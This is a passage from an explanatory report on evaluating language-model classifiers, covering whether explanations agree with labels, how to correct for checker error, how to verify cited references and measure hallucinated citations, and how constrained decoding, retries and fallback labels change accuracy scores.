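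Mikhailov and colleagues then used a natural-language inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another, to infer a verdict from each reason. Self-consistency is how often the inferred verdict matches the judge's actual verdict, averaged so that A, B and ties count equally. It ranged from 60.1% for LLaMA-3.1-8B to 86.9% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

LLaMA-3.1-8B appeared to contradict itself 40% of the time, but this should not be taken as its true rate because some of those mismatches are probably the checker's errors. When the researchers ran the same check on reasons written by people, it matched the writers' own choices only 82.7% of the time. People are unlikely to contradict themselves in the other 17% of cases, so most of those mismatches probably come from the checker. Its accuracy also varied by language, from 81–88% on human reasons in six languages to only 56% in Yoruba,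 which the researchers left out of these results.

They also asked people to infer the verdicts, using a procedure close to the one above. Two annotators per language (English, Norwegian and Urdu) read the reasons without seeing the original request or the two texts, and could answer "Can't tell". The sample had 390 reasons from judge models and, as a control, 75 from people. The annotators recovered the writer's choice from 99% of the human reasons. Both annotators read 135 of the judges' reasons and agreed on 92% of them (kappa 0.88). The inference model agreed with the annotators on only 72% of the judges' reasons.

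The difference is clearest when the judge's verdict was wrong, meaning that it differed from the human choice in the benchmark:

| Verdict inferred from the reason | By annotators | By the inference model |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's wrong verdict | 87% | 70% |
| The correct verdict | 2% | 14% |
| Neither of these | 11% | 16% |

Most answers in the annotators' last group are "Can't tell". Someone relying on the automatic check would therefore conclude that 30% of these reasons conflicted with the verdict, although the annotators found few real contradictions.

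### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

An evaluator who knows how often a checker makes mistakes can correct the measured rate. This requires two figures from a sample that people have also judged. Sensitivity is the share of real contradictions that the checker flags. Specificity is the share of other explanations that it correctly leaves unflagged. If *c* is the true contradiction rate, then

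flagged rate = c × sensitivity + (1 − c) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *c* gives

c = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a checker flags 8% of explanations and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The estimated true rate is

(0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.87 = 5.7%

In a test with 1,000 explanations, the checker would flag 80. About 57 of the 1,000 would be contradictory, and the checker would catch 52 of them. The other 28 flags, more than a third of the 80, would be false alarms.

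When contradictions are rare, the estimated contradiction rate depends heavily on specificity. Suppose the evaluator estimated the 97% specificity from 200 explanations without contradictions, of which the checker wrongly flagged 6. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the true contradiction rate could be anywhere between 1.9% and 7.4%, even if the other two figures were exact. The human-checked sample should therefore include many ordinary explanations as well as suspected contradictions.

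If the formula gives a negative result, the checker flagged fewer explanations than expected from false alarms alone, so the evaluator has no evidence of contradictions. This could be true of GPT-4o in the code-review study, where 2% of responses were flagged. A checker with a 3% false-alarm rate would flag about 3% of responses even if the model never contradicted itself.

An evaluator who does not count "unclear" explanations as flagged in the main test should not count them as flagged when measuring sensitivity and specificity. Both figures may vary by model and language, as they did for Yoruba, so comparing models requires a human-checked sample from each.

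### Explanations that agree with a wrong label

The annotators' results for PRIMEAPE also show why agreement between a reason and its verdict is not evidence that the verdict is correct. All the verdicts in the table above were wrong, but an evaluator who kept only the responses whose reasons supported the verdict would have kept 87% of them. "Wrong" here means different from one annotator's choice, which another person reviewed, and some of these choices are matters of taste.

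Mikhailov and colleagues masked wording that restates the verdict, such as "so B is better", to check that the result did not depend only on it. The inference model still recovered the judge's verdict from 59% of the reasons for wrong verdicts, down from 66%. The judges mostly gave arguments for the wrong choice, and many of these would probably persuade a reader who had not seen the two texts.

To check that an explanation is correct, someone has to compare it with the item itself. This would catch a common problem in the vulnerability study, where some models treated a possible consequence as one that the report had demonstrated. In one case, a frontier model inferred that an attacker could take over an account, which the report's author had never claimed. A reader who saw only the explanation could not know that the model had added the takeover.

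A correct label can have a wrong explanation. Jin and Chen took the faulty programs that models correctly rejected and compared each explanation with the known type of fault and its symptom. GPT-4o's explanations matched the symptom, such as incorrect output, in 95–100% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, but matched the type of fault in only 58–71%.

Some of these mismatches may come from the categories rather than the explanations. In the study's example, a program should count a number's digits by removing them until the number reaches 0, but it stops at 12. The model's explanation identified the faulty stopping condition and gave the right one. The explanation counted as a mismatch because it described the fault as missing logic, while the reference category was a wrong value. A developer could still have fixed the program from that explanation.

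Correctness is harder to check automatically than agreement. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested checkers for both. Their models decide whether an image is persuasive for a given message, such as "Make coffee at home", and explain why. To check agreement, GPT-5 judged whether the decision followed from the explanation. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 99.6%, measured against human readers' judgments.

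When GPT-5 judged whether the image supported the explanation's claims, it agreed with people only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.145). Clearer guidelines, five worked examples and a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, raised kappa to 0.418 and balanced accuracy to 80.1%. The three human readers also agreed with each other less on this question (kappa 0.68) than on whether the explanation matched the decision (kappa almost 1). The correction formula needs sensitivity and specificity separately, so balanced accuracy alone is not enough.

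### Testing what the answer depends on

Neither check tests faithfulness. To test it, an evaluator can change the evidence that the explanation cites and see whether the model's answer changes. Lee and colleagues had one model write instructions for weakening the cited evidence and another edit the image to match. They then compared the probability that the original model assigned to its first answer before and after the edit. If the cited evidence influenced the answer, the probability should fall.

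A similar test is possible for text. Suppose a model labels a threat "information disclosure" and cites the phrase "can eavesdrop on traffic". The evaluator can replace that phrase with something harmless and run the classifier again. As a control, the evaluator can also replace an unrelated phrase of about the same length, since any edit may change the answer a little.

Lee and colleagues used these tests to compare four small models before and after training on explanations that larger models had written. On average, the share of explanations that the image supported rose from 61.5% to 79.3%, and agreement with the decision rose by about nine percentage points. But the answers depended on the cited evidence less often than before training, which an evaluator who measured only the first two properties would have missed.

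The training material partly explains the high agreement. The larger models wrote its explanations after seeing the correct label, so they only had to justify it. In samples from this material, 98–100% of the explanations agreed with the label, but the images supported only 80–86% of them.

In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) similarly trained a small model to detect AI-written text and explain its verdicts. They trained it on explanations from GPT-5, keeping only those that came with the correct verdict. They report that the model's explanations generally support its verdicts. Training on such examples should produce this agreement whether or not the stated reasons determine the verdict.

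Editing tests can also go wrong. Human readers judged that about 75% of the edited images had the intended effect, and an edit can alter parts of the image that the explanation doesn't mention. The score counts any fall in probability as a success, however small, so a model whose probabilities moved up and down at random would pass about half the time. The researchers ran controls with other kinds of edits to check for such effects, but they acknowledge that the test cannot show that a model relied on its stated reasons.

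Patil had DeepSeek-R1 classify film reviews, news articles and short descriptions and explain each label. Patil then compared the explanations with evidence from a simple word-based classifier, which identified the words in each text that supported or opposed a label. DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned more of the opposing words when it was wrong than when it was right. This pattern might help a reviewer choose which answers to check first. The comparison doesn't test faithfulness, because the evidence comes from a different classifier, and Patil makes the same distinction.

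### Whether a contradiction makes an output invalid

The STRIDE rule that contradictory responses are invalid makes sense if an analyst will read the whole response. An analyst who gets the label "tampering" with an argument for spoofing has to classify the threat again. The rule makes less sense if software uses the label and ignores the explanation, because the contradiction then doesn't affect the result.

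Treating contradictions as invalid can also raise a model's score. Suppose a single-label test has 100 outputs:

| | Explanation supports the label | Explanation is unclear | Explanation contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label is right | 75 | 3 | 2 |
| Label is wrong | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The same responses get different accuracies depending on how the evaluator treats the ten contradictions. Scoring every label gives 80%. Leaving out the ten as invalid gives a valid-only accuracy of 78/90, or 86.7%, because eight of the removed labels were wrong. Counting them as failures gives an all-items accuracy of 78%.

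An automatic checker's false alarms would also turn usable answers into invalid ones. In the example with an 8% flagged rate, this would happen to about 28 outputs in every 1,000. The correction formula can adjust the overall contradiction rate, but it can't identify which flags are wrong, so it can't correct a score that depends on individual flags.

For most tests, it is therefore better to score the label as given and report contradictions separately, with the flagged rate, the corrected rate and a table like the one above. If a product will reject contradictory responses or send them to a person, the evaluator should instead use the product's own checker and count every response it flags, including false alarms, as invalid in the main score, because users will not receive those answers either.

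## How to check cited references

Under the STRIDE study's rules, an invented reference beside a clear label does not lower penalised F1, which depends only on the labels and the invalid-output rate. Pourhanifeh and colleagues find such references particularly concerning because users may trust a label more when an official standard seems to support it.

The untraceable standard in their study is "ETSI EN 301 531", which a model cited after labelling an attack that reveals a phone's location. ETSI is a European body that publishes telecommunications standards. An evaluator has to check whether a standard with that number exists and, if it does, whether it supports the labels. The second check is needed because a model could cite a real standard, such as the 5G security specification TS 33.501, for a claim that the standard doesn't contain.

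### Looking up a reference

An existence check has four steps:

1. Split the reference into title, authors, year, venue and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). Keep the original text, because a splitting error can make a real reference untraceable.
2. Look up the identifier, then search for the title in at least two databases. For a standard, search the catalogue of the body that publishes it.
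3. Compare each detail with the closest record.
4. Record the reference as found, conflicting or unresolved.

A reference is conflicting if it points to a real work but some of its details are wrong, or if its identifier belongs to a different work. It is unresolved if no record matches it well enough to decide.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, automated these steps with two databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar. Their program gives each candidate record a score:

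s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap of the authors' surnames, *y* the agreement of the years and *v* the similarity of the venues, all from 0 to 1. A year that is off by one gets half credit. The program labels a reference "existing" at 0.85 or above, "unresolved" from 0.60 to 0.85, and "fabricated" below that or if it finds no candidate. These invented cases show how the formula works:

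| Comparison with the closest record | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Everything matches except the year, which is off by one | 0.925 | Existing |
| Title similarity is 0.76 and everything else matches | 0.856 | Existing |
| Title, year and venue match, but no author does | 0.80 | Unresolved |
| Title similarity is 0.70, year and venue match, but no author does | 0.62 | Unresolved |

The second reference could be an invented title attached to a real team and conference. The third and fourth get the same label, although the third is probably a real paper with the wrong authors and the fourth may not exist. An evaluator should therefore save the comparison of each detail as well as the total.

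In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared only titles and accepted a similarity above 0.9. This suited their aim of finding works that can't be traced, but a reference with a real title and invented authors would pass.

### Why an unresolved reference may be real

No database covers every source. Xu and colleagues ran their program on about 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight artificial intelligence and security conferences. It flagged 2,530, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them by hand. They found that 1,301 (51.4%) were valid references the program had failed to match, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and only 739 (29.2%) were invalid.

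An invalid reference does not always come from a language model. 16 of the papers cited AugMix under the same wrong title, and the researchers found that the "cite" button on a conference website returned that title. A failed search is not enough to prove that a work does not exist. In one case, the researchers read through the complete proceedings of the conference named in a reference and confirmed that the paper was not there.

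When a search fails to find a reference that came straight from a model, the reference is much less likely to be real. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 unresolved references from their experiment by hand. They judged 16 to be fabricated, found 4 to be real and could not settle the other 15. Scoring every unresolved reference the same way would therefore have either missed many fabrications or counted some real papers as fabricated.

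### How often models invent references

In a closed-book test, the model must produce references from memory, without search. Zhao and colleagues published such a test in March 2026. They gave four models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B) 144 research questions and asked for a paragraph with a list of references. Across five prompts, the models produced 17,443 references. The highest existence rate for any model and prompt was 47.5%, from Claude Sonnet when it wrote a survey of related work. If the hand-checked sample is representative, adding the real papers among the unresolved references would raise this to about 52%.

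One prompt restricted the references to a range of recent years. At most 2.6% of the references were outside the range, but the share of references that existed fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. A check of only the format and dates would have passed nearly all of these references.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models tested without search on four subjects. The share classed as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate than Haiku 4.5, 48.8%, so newer models are not always more reliable. Naser's main figures count every reference without a strong match as hallucinated. Naser also had a model with web search recheck 75 references with no adequate match, and it classed 8 as real, so the published rates are probably somewhat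 too high.

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of computer science references in JSON. Of 22,800 responses, 90.58% had the requested format, but 50.29% of the references extracted from them were invalid. The results for individual models show how little the format reveals:

| Model | Responses in the right format | Invalid references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100.0% | 21.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99.0% | 80.0% |
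| GPT-5 | 97.9% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.7% | 14.2% |

The 50.29% excludes references that the models failed to supply in a readable form. The researchers requested 375,440 references and could verify 164,933, or 43.9%. The prompt also required an exact number of references and forbade an empty list, so a model that could name only six suitable papers was not allowed to list only six.

The researchers turned on an online-search setting and step-by-step reasoning for some of the requests. The average invalid rate was slightly higher with them (54.8%) than without (52.7%). However, the researchers used a third-party service and warn that its settings may not have activated the companies' full search tools, so the result is weak evidence about how well a model cites when search works properly.

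Search-equipped systems performed better in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026). The researchers checked the web addresses that ten systems cited in answers to research questions, and between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work. They looked for each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed dead addresses with an archived copy as real pages that had since disappeared, and dead addresses without one as hallucinated, which gave hallucination rates from 3% to 13%.

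The archive check separates addresses that once worked from those that may never have existed, two problems that need different solutions. With OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report, 10.1% of addresses were dead, but about two thirds of those had once worked. With four other OpenAI models, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have existed. The check can also miss errors, because a working address may lead to an irrelevant page.

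Averaging the closed-book rates with these would be a mistake because one set counts publications, the other counts web addresses, and the tasks and models also differ. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so none of the figures is a good estimate for a current classifier. Rates also vary by subject, so an evaluator needs a measurement from the actual task. In a further test by Rao and colleagues, 4.0% of the web addresses in Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers about mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% in its answers about healthcare.

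A classifier's output may include citations even when the prompt doesn't request any. Naser found no references in 3,030 responses to such prompts, and concludes that requesting references causes models to invent them. But one model cited a standard, "ETSI EN 301 531", in response to the STRIDE prompt, which called only for category names. The difference may be partly due to Naser's parser. For prompts that didn't request references, it required at least two signs of a formal citation, such as an author and year together with a journal name, so it would probably have missed this standard. A parser for a security task should also look for standard numbers, vulnerability identifiers and web addresses.

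### How false alarms add up

A verifier, a program or model that decides whether a reference is genuine, can miss invented references and flag real ones. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 verifiers on 2,526 references with 14 kinds of fault, including invented DOIs, swapped authors and titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. The share of real references wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. A simple DOI check had the lowest rate, but it caught only 21.8% of the faulty references.

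The usefulness of a flag depends on how common faulty references are. Suppose 20 references in 1,000 are faulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged references without looking them up, caught 47.6% of faulty ones and wrongly flagged 5.0% of real ones. It would flag about 10 of the 20 faulty references and 49 of the 980 real ones, so only about 16% of its flags would be correct. The table repeats this calculation for three verifiers, assuming that their error rates stay the same:

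| Verifier | Faulty references caught | Real references flagged | Correct flags if 2% are faulty | If 10% are faulty | If 50% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 51% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% | 39% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% | 13% | 56% |

Kim and colleagues consider a rate of 2% realistic for papers submitted to a conference. At that rate, most flags from every verifier in the table are false alarms. In a closed-book test where half of the references are invented, most flags would be correct, and the larger problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the faulty references it misses. The correction for checker error for contradictory explanations also works here, as long as the evaluator measures the verifier's error rates on similar references.

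Giving GPT-5.1 access to three databases raised the share of faulty references it caught from 83.7% to 96.7%, but also raised the share of real references it wrongly flagged from 41.1% to 47.8%. Kim and colleagues explain that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Suppose each database independently lacks a random 5% of real papers. Flagging every reference missing from at least one database would wrongly flag 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of real references, while flagging only those missing from all three would wrongly flag about one in 8,000. In practice, the second figure would be higher, because new or obscure papers are often missing from all three.

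New papers are also difficult because a model may never have seen them in training. Without database access, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of real references to papers from 2024 and 2025. Kim and colleagues recommend having a person check a reference if only one database lacks it, and flagging it if every database lacks it or if its details conflict with a record.

Evaluators disagree about which errors count. A citation that names the wrong conference for a real paper is inaccurate, but a reader can still find the paper. Kim and colleagues show that accepting such citations can change which verifier ranks first. Recording the type of each error lets readers apply their own definition.

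### From references to responses

A small failure rate per reference can affect many responses. If a response has *k* references and each is invented with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is invented is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each reference independently has a 5% chance of being invented, a response with five references has a 22.6% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of containing at least one invented reference. To keep the share of such responses below 5%, the rate per reference would have to be about 1%.

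Inventions may not be independent, because a model may invent several references in one answer on a subject its training covered poorly. If each response cites five references and 5% of all references are invented, the share of responses with at least one invention could be anywhere from 5%, if every reference in those responses is invented, to 25%, if no response has more than one. The evaluator should therefore count these responses directly.

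The share of references that are invalid and the share of papers that contain one are also far apart in published work. The 739 invalid references that Xu and colleagues confirmed were 0.034% of all the references they checked, but they affected 1.07% of the papers. Small rates also produce large totals. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references and conservatively estimates that 146,932 hallucinated ones appeared in 2025 alone.

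Hallucinated web addresses are most common in long reports. In Rao and colleagues' study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent cited an average of 113 addresses per report, and 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report, were hallucinated.

### Whether the source supports the claim

None of these rates measures support. Zhao and colleagues name it as an important next step, and Kim and colleagues limit their test to bibliographic details. Someone has to open the source and compare it with the claim:

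1. Write down the exact claim that the reference is supposed to support.
2. Find the relevant passage. If the prompt asks the model for a section number and a short quotation, a program can check whether the quotation appears in the source.
3. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. If the source is behind a paywall or otherwise unavailable, record that the check was impossible.

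A genuine quotation may not support the model's claim. For example, a model could label an item "tampering" and quote a standard's statement that an attacker who reads traffic threatens confidentiality. The person checking the quotation should see the claim but not the item's reference label, because knowing that the classification is correct could make weak support look stronger.

Checking that a cited page supports the claim is more important when models can repair their own links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing web addresses and let them revise their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two models. A model can lower this share by replacing a dead link with any page that loads, so the new pages may not support the claims.

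### Reporting failures and blocking outputs

The reference-failure rate is the share of cited references that do not exist as described or do not support the claim. Evaluators should report it alongside F1 and the invalid-output rate. Checking whether references support their claims takes time, so evaluators can estimate that part of the rate from a random sample.

Suppose a classifier produces 1,000 references. The existence check finds 900, confirms that 40 are invented or have seriously wrong details, and leaves 60 unresolved. A reader then checks 200 of the 900 and finds that 30, or 15%, do not support the claim, which suggests about 135 among all 900. The reference-failure rate is (40 + 135) / 1,000, or 17.5%, if all the unresolved references are sound, and 23.5% if they all fail. Publishing both figures is more honest than choosing one. The range does not include the uncertainty from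 checking only a sample.

The evaluator should also publish the share of responses with at least one failed reference, the share that cite anything, and the average number of references per response. A model that never cites a source has no failed references, but it also gives the user nothing to check.

Whether a failed reference should block an output depends on who uses the output. If software reads only the label, the system can deliver the label and log the failed reference. If an analyst will see the reference or copy it into a report, the system should not deliver a reference that a check has shown to be invented or irrelevant. It can remove the reference and keep the label if the label has other support. If the explanation depends on the cited source, as in "the standard classes this as tampering", a person should review the whole answer.

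An unresolved reference should go to a person rather than trigger automatic rejection. The more references a response has, the more likely it is that at least one will be wrongly flagged, just as it is more likely that at least one will be invented. If its errors are independent, a verifier that wrongly flags 5% of real references would block 22.6% of responses with five real references each. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate of 16.1%, it would block 58%.

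Conferences have faced the same decision with more at stake, because rejecting a paper accuses its authors of misconduct. ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, used an automatic checker that raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a title into English. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper before the organisers rejected any, and authors could appeal. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, also had experts check the automatic flags on its accepted papers, and they found more than 100 papers that cited non-existent work.

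Having three people review each answer isn't feasible when a classifier handles thousands of alerts a day. The developer can reserve human review for answers where the reference would affect a decision, and show the rest without their unresolved references. If the product withholds an answer because of a reference, the evaluator should count that answer as a failure in the all-items score, even if its label was correct.

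## How constrained output, retries and voting change the scores

Developers can deal with invalid outputs before they reach a user by restricting the model to a fixed format, repeating failed requests, filling gaps with a default label, or running the model several times and taking a vote. Each method lowers the invalid-output rate, but some of the answers it adds will be wrong, and users can't tell them apart from the rest.

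### How constrained decoding works

For each token it writes, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the decoding program chooses one. Constrained decoding limits which tokens the program can choose. The developer supplies a list of labels, or a schema that specifies which fields a JSON record must have and what type of value goes in each. Before each choice, software blocks every token that can't lead to a permitted output.

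Take the attacker who secretly reads traffic on a network link. These invented probabilities for the first token show how the filter can change the answer when only the six STRIDE categories are allowed:

| First token | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| "Eaves", as in "Eavesdropping" | 70% | Blocked |
| "Elevation", as in "Elevation of privilege" | 15% | 56% |
| "Information", as in "Information disclosure" | 12% | 44% |
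| "Cannot", as in "Cannot tell" | 3% | Blocked |

Without the filter, a greedy decoder would output "Eavesdropping", which isn't a STRIDE category, so the parser would report it as invalid. With the filter, it would output "Elevation of privilege", which is wrong but passes every format check. The filter only rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%, which adds no information about the threat.

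The filter rules out labels outside the list, garbled text and, in a single-label task, conflicting answers. It can't prevent a provider from blocking the request, and an answer can still be incomplete if it reaches the token limit.

### How a visible failure becomes a silent error

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 outputs in a single-label task, and 100 of them are invalid. The developer turns on constrained decoding, which forces those 100 into labels, and 40 of the new labels are right. If the other 900 labels stay the same, the scores change as follows:

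| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 720 | 760 |
| Wrong labels | 180 | 240 |
| Invalid outputs | 100 | 0 |
| Invalid-output rate | 10% | 0% |
| Valid-only accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| All-items accuracy | 72% | 76% |

The invalid-output rate falls to zero, but 60 new silent errors increase the number of wrong labels reaching users by a third. Accuracy on all items rises because 40 of the forced labels are right, while accuracy on valid outputs falls because the forced labels are less accurate than the others. Whether 40 more right labels are worth 60 more silent errors depends on how much a right label helps and how much harm a silent error does.

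The developer should also compare the forced labels with the result of always choosing the most common category. If 45 of the 100 items belong to that category, this default would label 45 items correctly, more than the model's forced answers did.

The other 900 labels may also change, because the filter acts on every response. The evaluator should run both versions on the same items and count the right labels that became wrong and the failures that became right.

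### Adding a "cannot determine" label

A "cannot determine" label lets the model decline with a valid output. Suppose the model uses it for 70 of the 100 difficult items and labels the other 30, getting 20 right. Silent errors fall from 240 to 190, and a person can review the 70 declined items. But all-items accuracy is 74%, two points lower than when the model had to guess.

An evaluator who reports only all-items accuracy would therefore prefer the version that guesses. The report also needs the abstention rate (7% here) and the accuracy on answered items (740/930, or 79.6%). As with an "INVALID" class, macro F1 should leave out "cannot determine" unless some reference labels use it. In a multi-label task, the schema should prevent the model from combining "cannot determine" with a category.

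Models that are allowed to decline an item don't always do so when they should. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested whether models avoid calling a function (sending a structured request to another program) when none of the available functions fits the task. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%. Yet Llama and Mistral were almost equally accurate when a call was appropriate, at 55.5% and 54.5%. A classification test should therefore include some items that can't be classified from the text, and the evaluator should also check how often the model declines items that can be classified.

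### When constraints help and when they do harm

Constraints help most when a model's answer is right but in the wrong form. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as copying details from a receipt into a JSON record. Without a constraint, between 78.6% and 100% of outputs fitted the schema, depending on the model. Adding one raised this to 100% for every model. Content accuracy mostly rose too. For Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from 0.771 to 0.986 with one constraint tool and to 0.929 with another. Two models had written prices as text where the schema required numbers, and the constraint corrected this.

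The constraint didn't help when the model had misunderstood the task. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model wrote only the search, and the schema accepted this output because the schema required at least one call, not both. Another model's constrained output included both calls and got full marks, but the body of the email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan's test is small, so each task is worth about seven percentage points of the validity rate.

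Constraining the output changes little when its format is already valid. In Verma's function-calling test, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B always wrote valid calls, and enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy. Enforcement raised Qwen3-8B's rate of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

Larger models show a similar gap between valid records and correct ones. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, asked 21 models to extract facts into JSON records from ordinary text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. For every model, more than 84% of records fitted the schema, but no model got more than 80.4% of the values exactly right. The main test only described the schema in the prompt. In a follow-up, Singh and colleagues enforced it for three models on 115 meeting transcripts:

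| Model | Fits the schema, requested | Fits the schema, enforced | Values right, requested | Values right, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Values in a record that fails the schema score zero on the benchmark, so dividing the value score by the pass rate gives the accuracy among records that passed. Enforcing the schema barely changed this accuracy, which went from 27.6% to 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 24.6% to 24.4% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and from 20.7% to 21.4% for GPT-5.4. Enforcement mainly changed how many records were usable. It should have made every record fit the schema, but almost a fifth of GPT-5.4's records still failed. The limit of 2,048 tokens per response may have cut some of them off.

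Constraints can do harm when a model has to work out its answer. Verma gave three models 200 school mathematics problems and separated the effect of requesting JSON from the effect of enforcing it:

| Model | No format requested | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

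Requesting JSON had little effect on scores or raised them. Enforcing it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25 points but Qwen3-8B's by only about one, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found a similar problem in three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The tasks included short sums and logic puzzles, and the enforced schema allowed only the answer.

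| Measure | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Output fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid record | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in a valid record | 49.5% | 88.9% |

How much the constraint lowers accuracy depends on the parser that the product would otherwise use. If the software accepts only valid records, enforcement lowers accuracy by one point, which is within the margin of error. If a tolerant parser could read the right answers in malformed records, enforcement lowers it by almost nine points. In both cases, wrong answers in valid records rise by 39 points. The effect again varied by model, and enforcement improved the accuracy of SmolLM2, which often produced invalid JSON without it.

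In Ray's most striking test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%. All 104 wrong entries under enforcement had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, and 102 had no other mistake. This is better evidence that a constraint can damage one field than that it harms reasoning in general.

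Letting the model write out its reasoning seems to reduce the harm. In a smaller test of four models, Ray found that 26.8% of outputs were valid and right with the answer-only schema, 36.5% when the schema included a field for reasoning, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem first and the system put the answer into the schema afterwards. Ray's advice is to "reason free, constrain late", which a classifier could follow by explaining its decision in ordinary text and then choosing a label in a second, constrained step. The evaluator would need to check that the label matches the conclusion of the first step.

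Complicated schemas can fail altogether with structured output. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on extracting data from 35 PDF documents. The number of valid outputs fell from 107 of 210 with the schema in the prompt to 77 with the providers' own structured-output features. Most of the drop came from the résumé schema, which every provider rejected, although 26 of the 42 résumé outputs had been valid with the schema in the prompt. On the other documents, the number of valid outputs fell from 81 to 77.

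The share of fields GPT-5 extracted correctly from credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's share for research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. Neither method produced any valid output for a financial schema with 369 fields.

Most classifiers need only a short list of labels, which providers are unlikely to reject. The main risks are that the model has no room to reason and that it must choose a label even when none fits.

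### When asking again works

Two retries reduce a 10% failure rate to 0.1³, or 0.1%, if each attempt is independent. But failures often depend on the item. If 8% of items always fail and the others fail at random about 2.2% of the time, the failure rate on the first attempt is still 10%, but two retries reduce it only to 8%.

The two cases look the same after one attempt, so the evaluator should measure how often items that fail the first attempt also fail the second. Under greedy decoding, repeating an identical request will usually produce the same output, so a retry needs random sampling or a changed prompt to have much chance of success.

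*SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell universal norms from those of a particular culture. Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 74 responses that the parser couldn't read. Liang and colleagues sent each of these requests again, but the parser couldn't read any of the new responses either.

Liang and colleagues recovered 466 answers on the three classification tasks by reparsing stored responses from Claude Haiku 4.5 with more permissive patterns, without making any new requests. Many of the remaining failures were refusals, which they did not retry because the model would refuse again. It therefore makes sense to check the parser before paying for retries.

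Their scoring rule keeps unreadable responses in the denominator but does not count them as errors, so these responses lower a model's error rate just as correct answers do.

A retry should depend only on whether the output was valid, because the classifier in use won't have reference labels to check its answers against. The evaluator should fix the maximum number of attempts in advance and report the accuracy of labels from retries separately, because the items that need retries may be harder than the rest and a valid second answer may be little better than a guess.

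### Fallback labels

When retries fail, some systems insert a default label. This reduces the invalid-output rate to zero, but the effect on accuracy depends on which items failed. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 messages are threats, and two threat detectors each fail on 10 messages, one only on threats and the other only on harmless messages.

| Default label | Detector that fails on threats | Detector that fails on harmless messages |
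|---|---|---|
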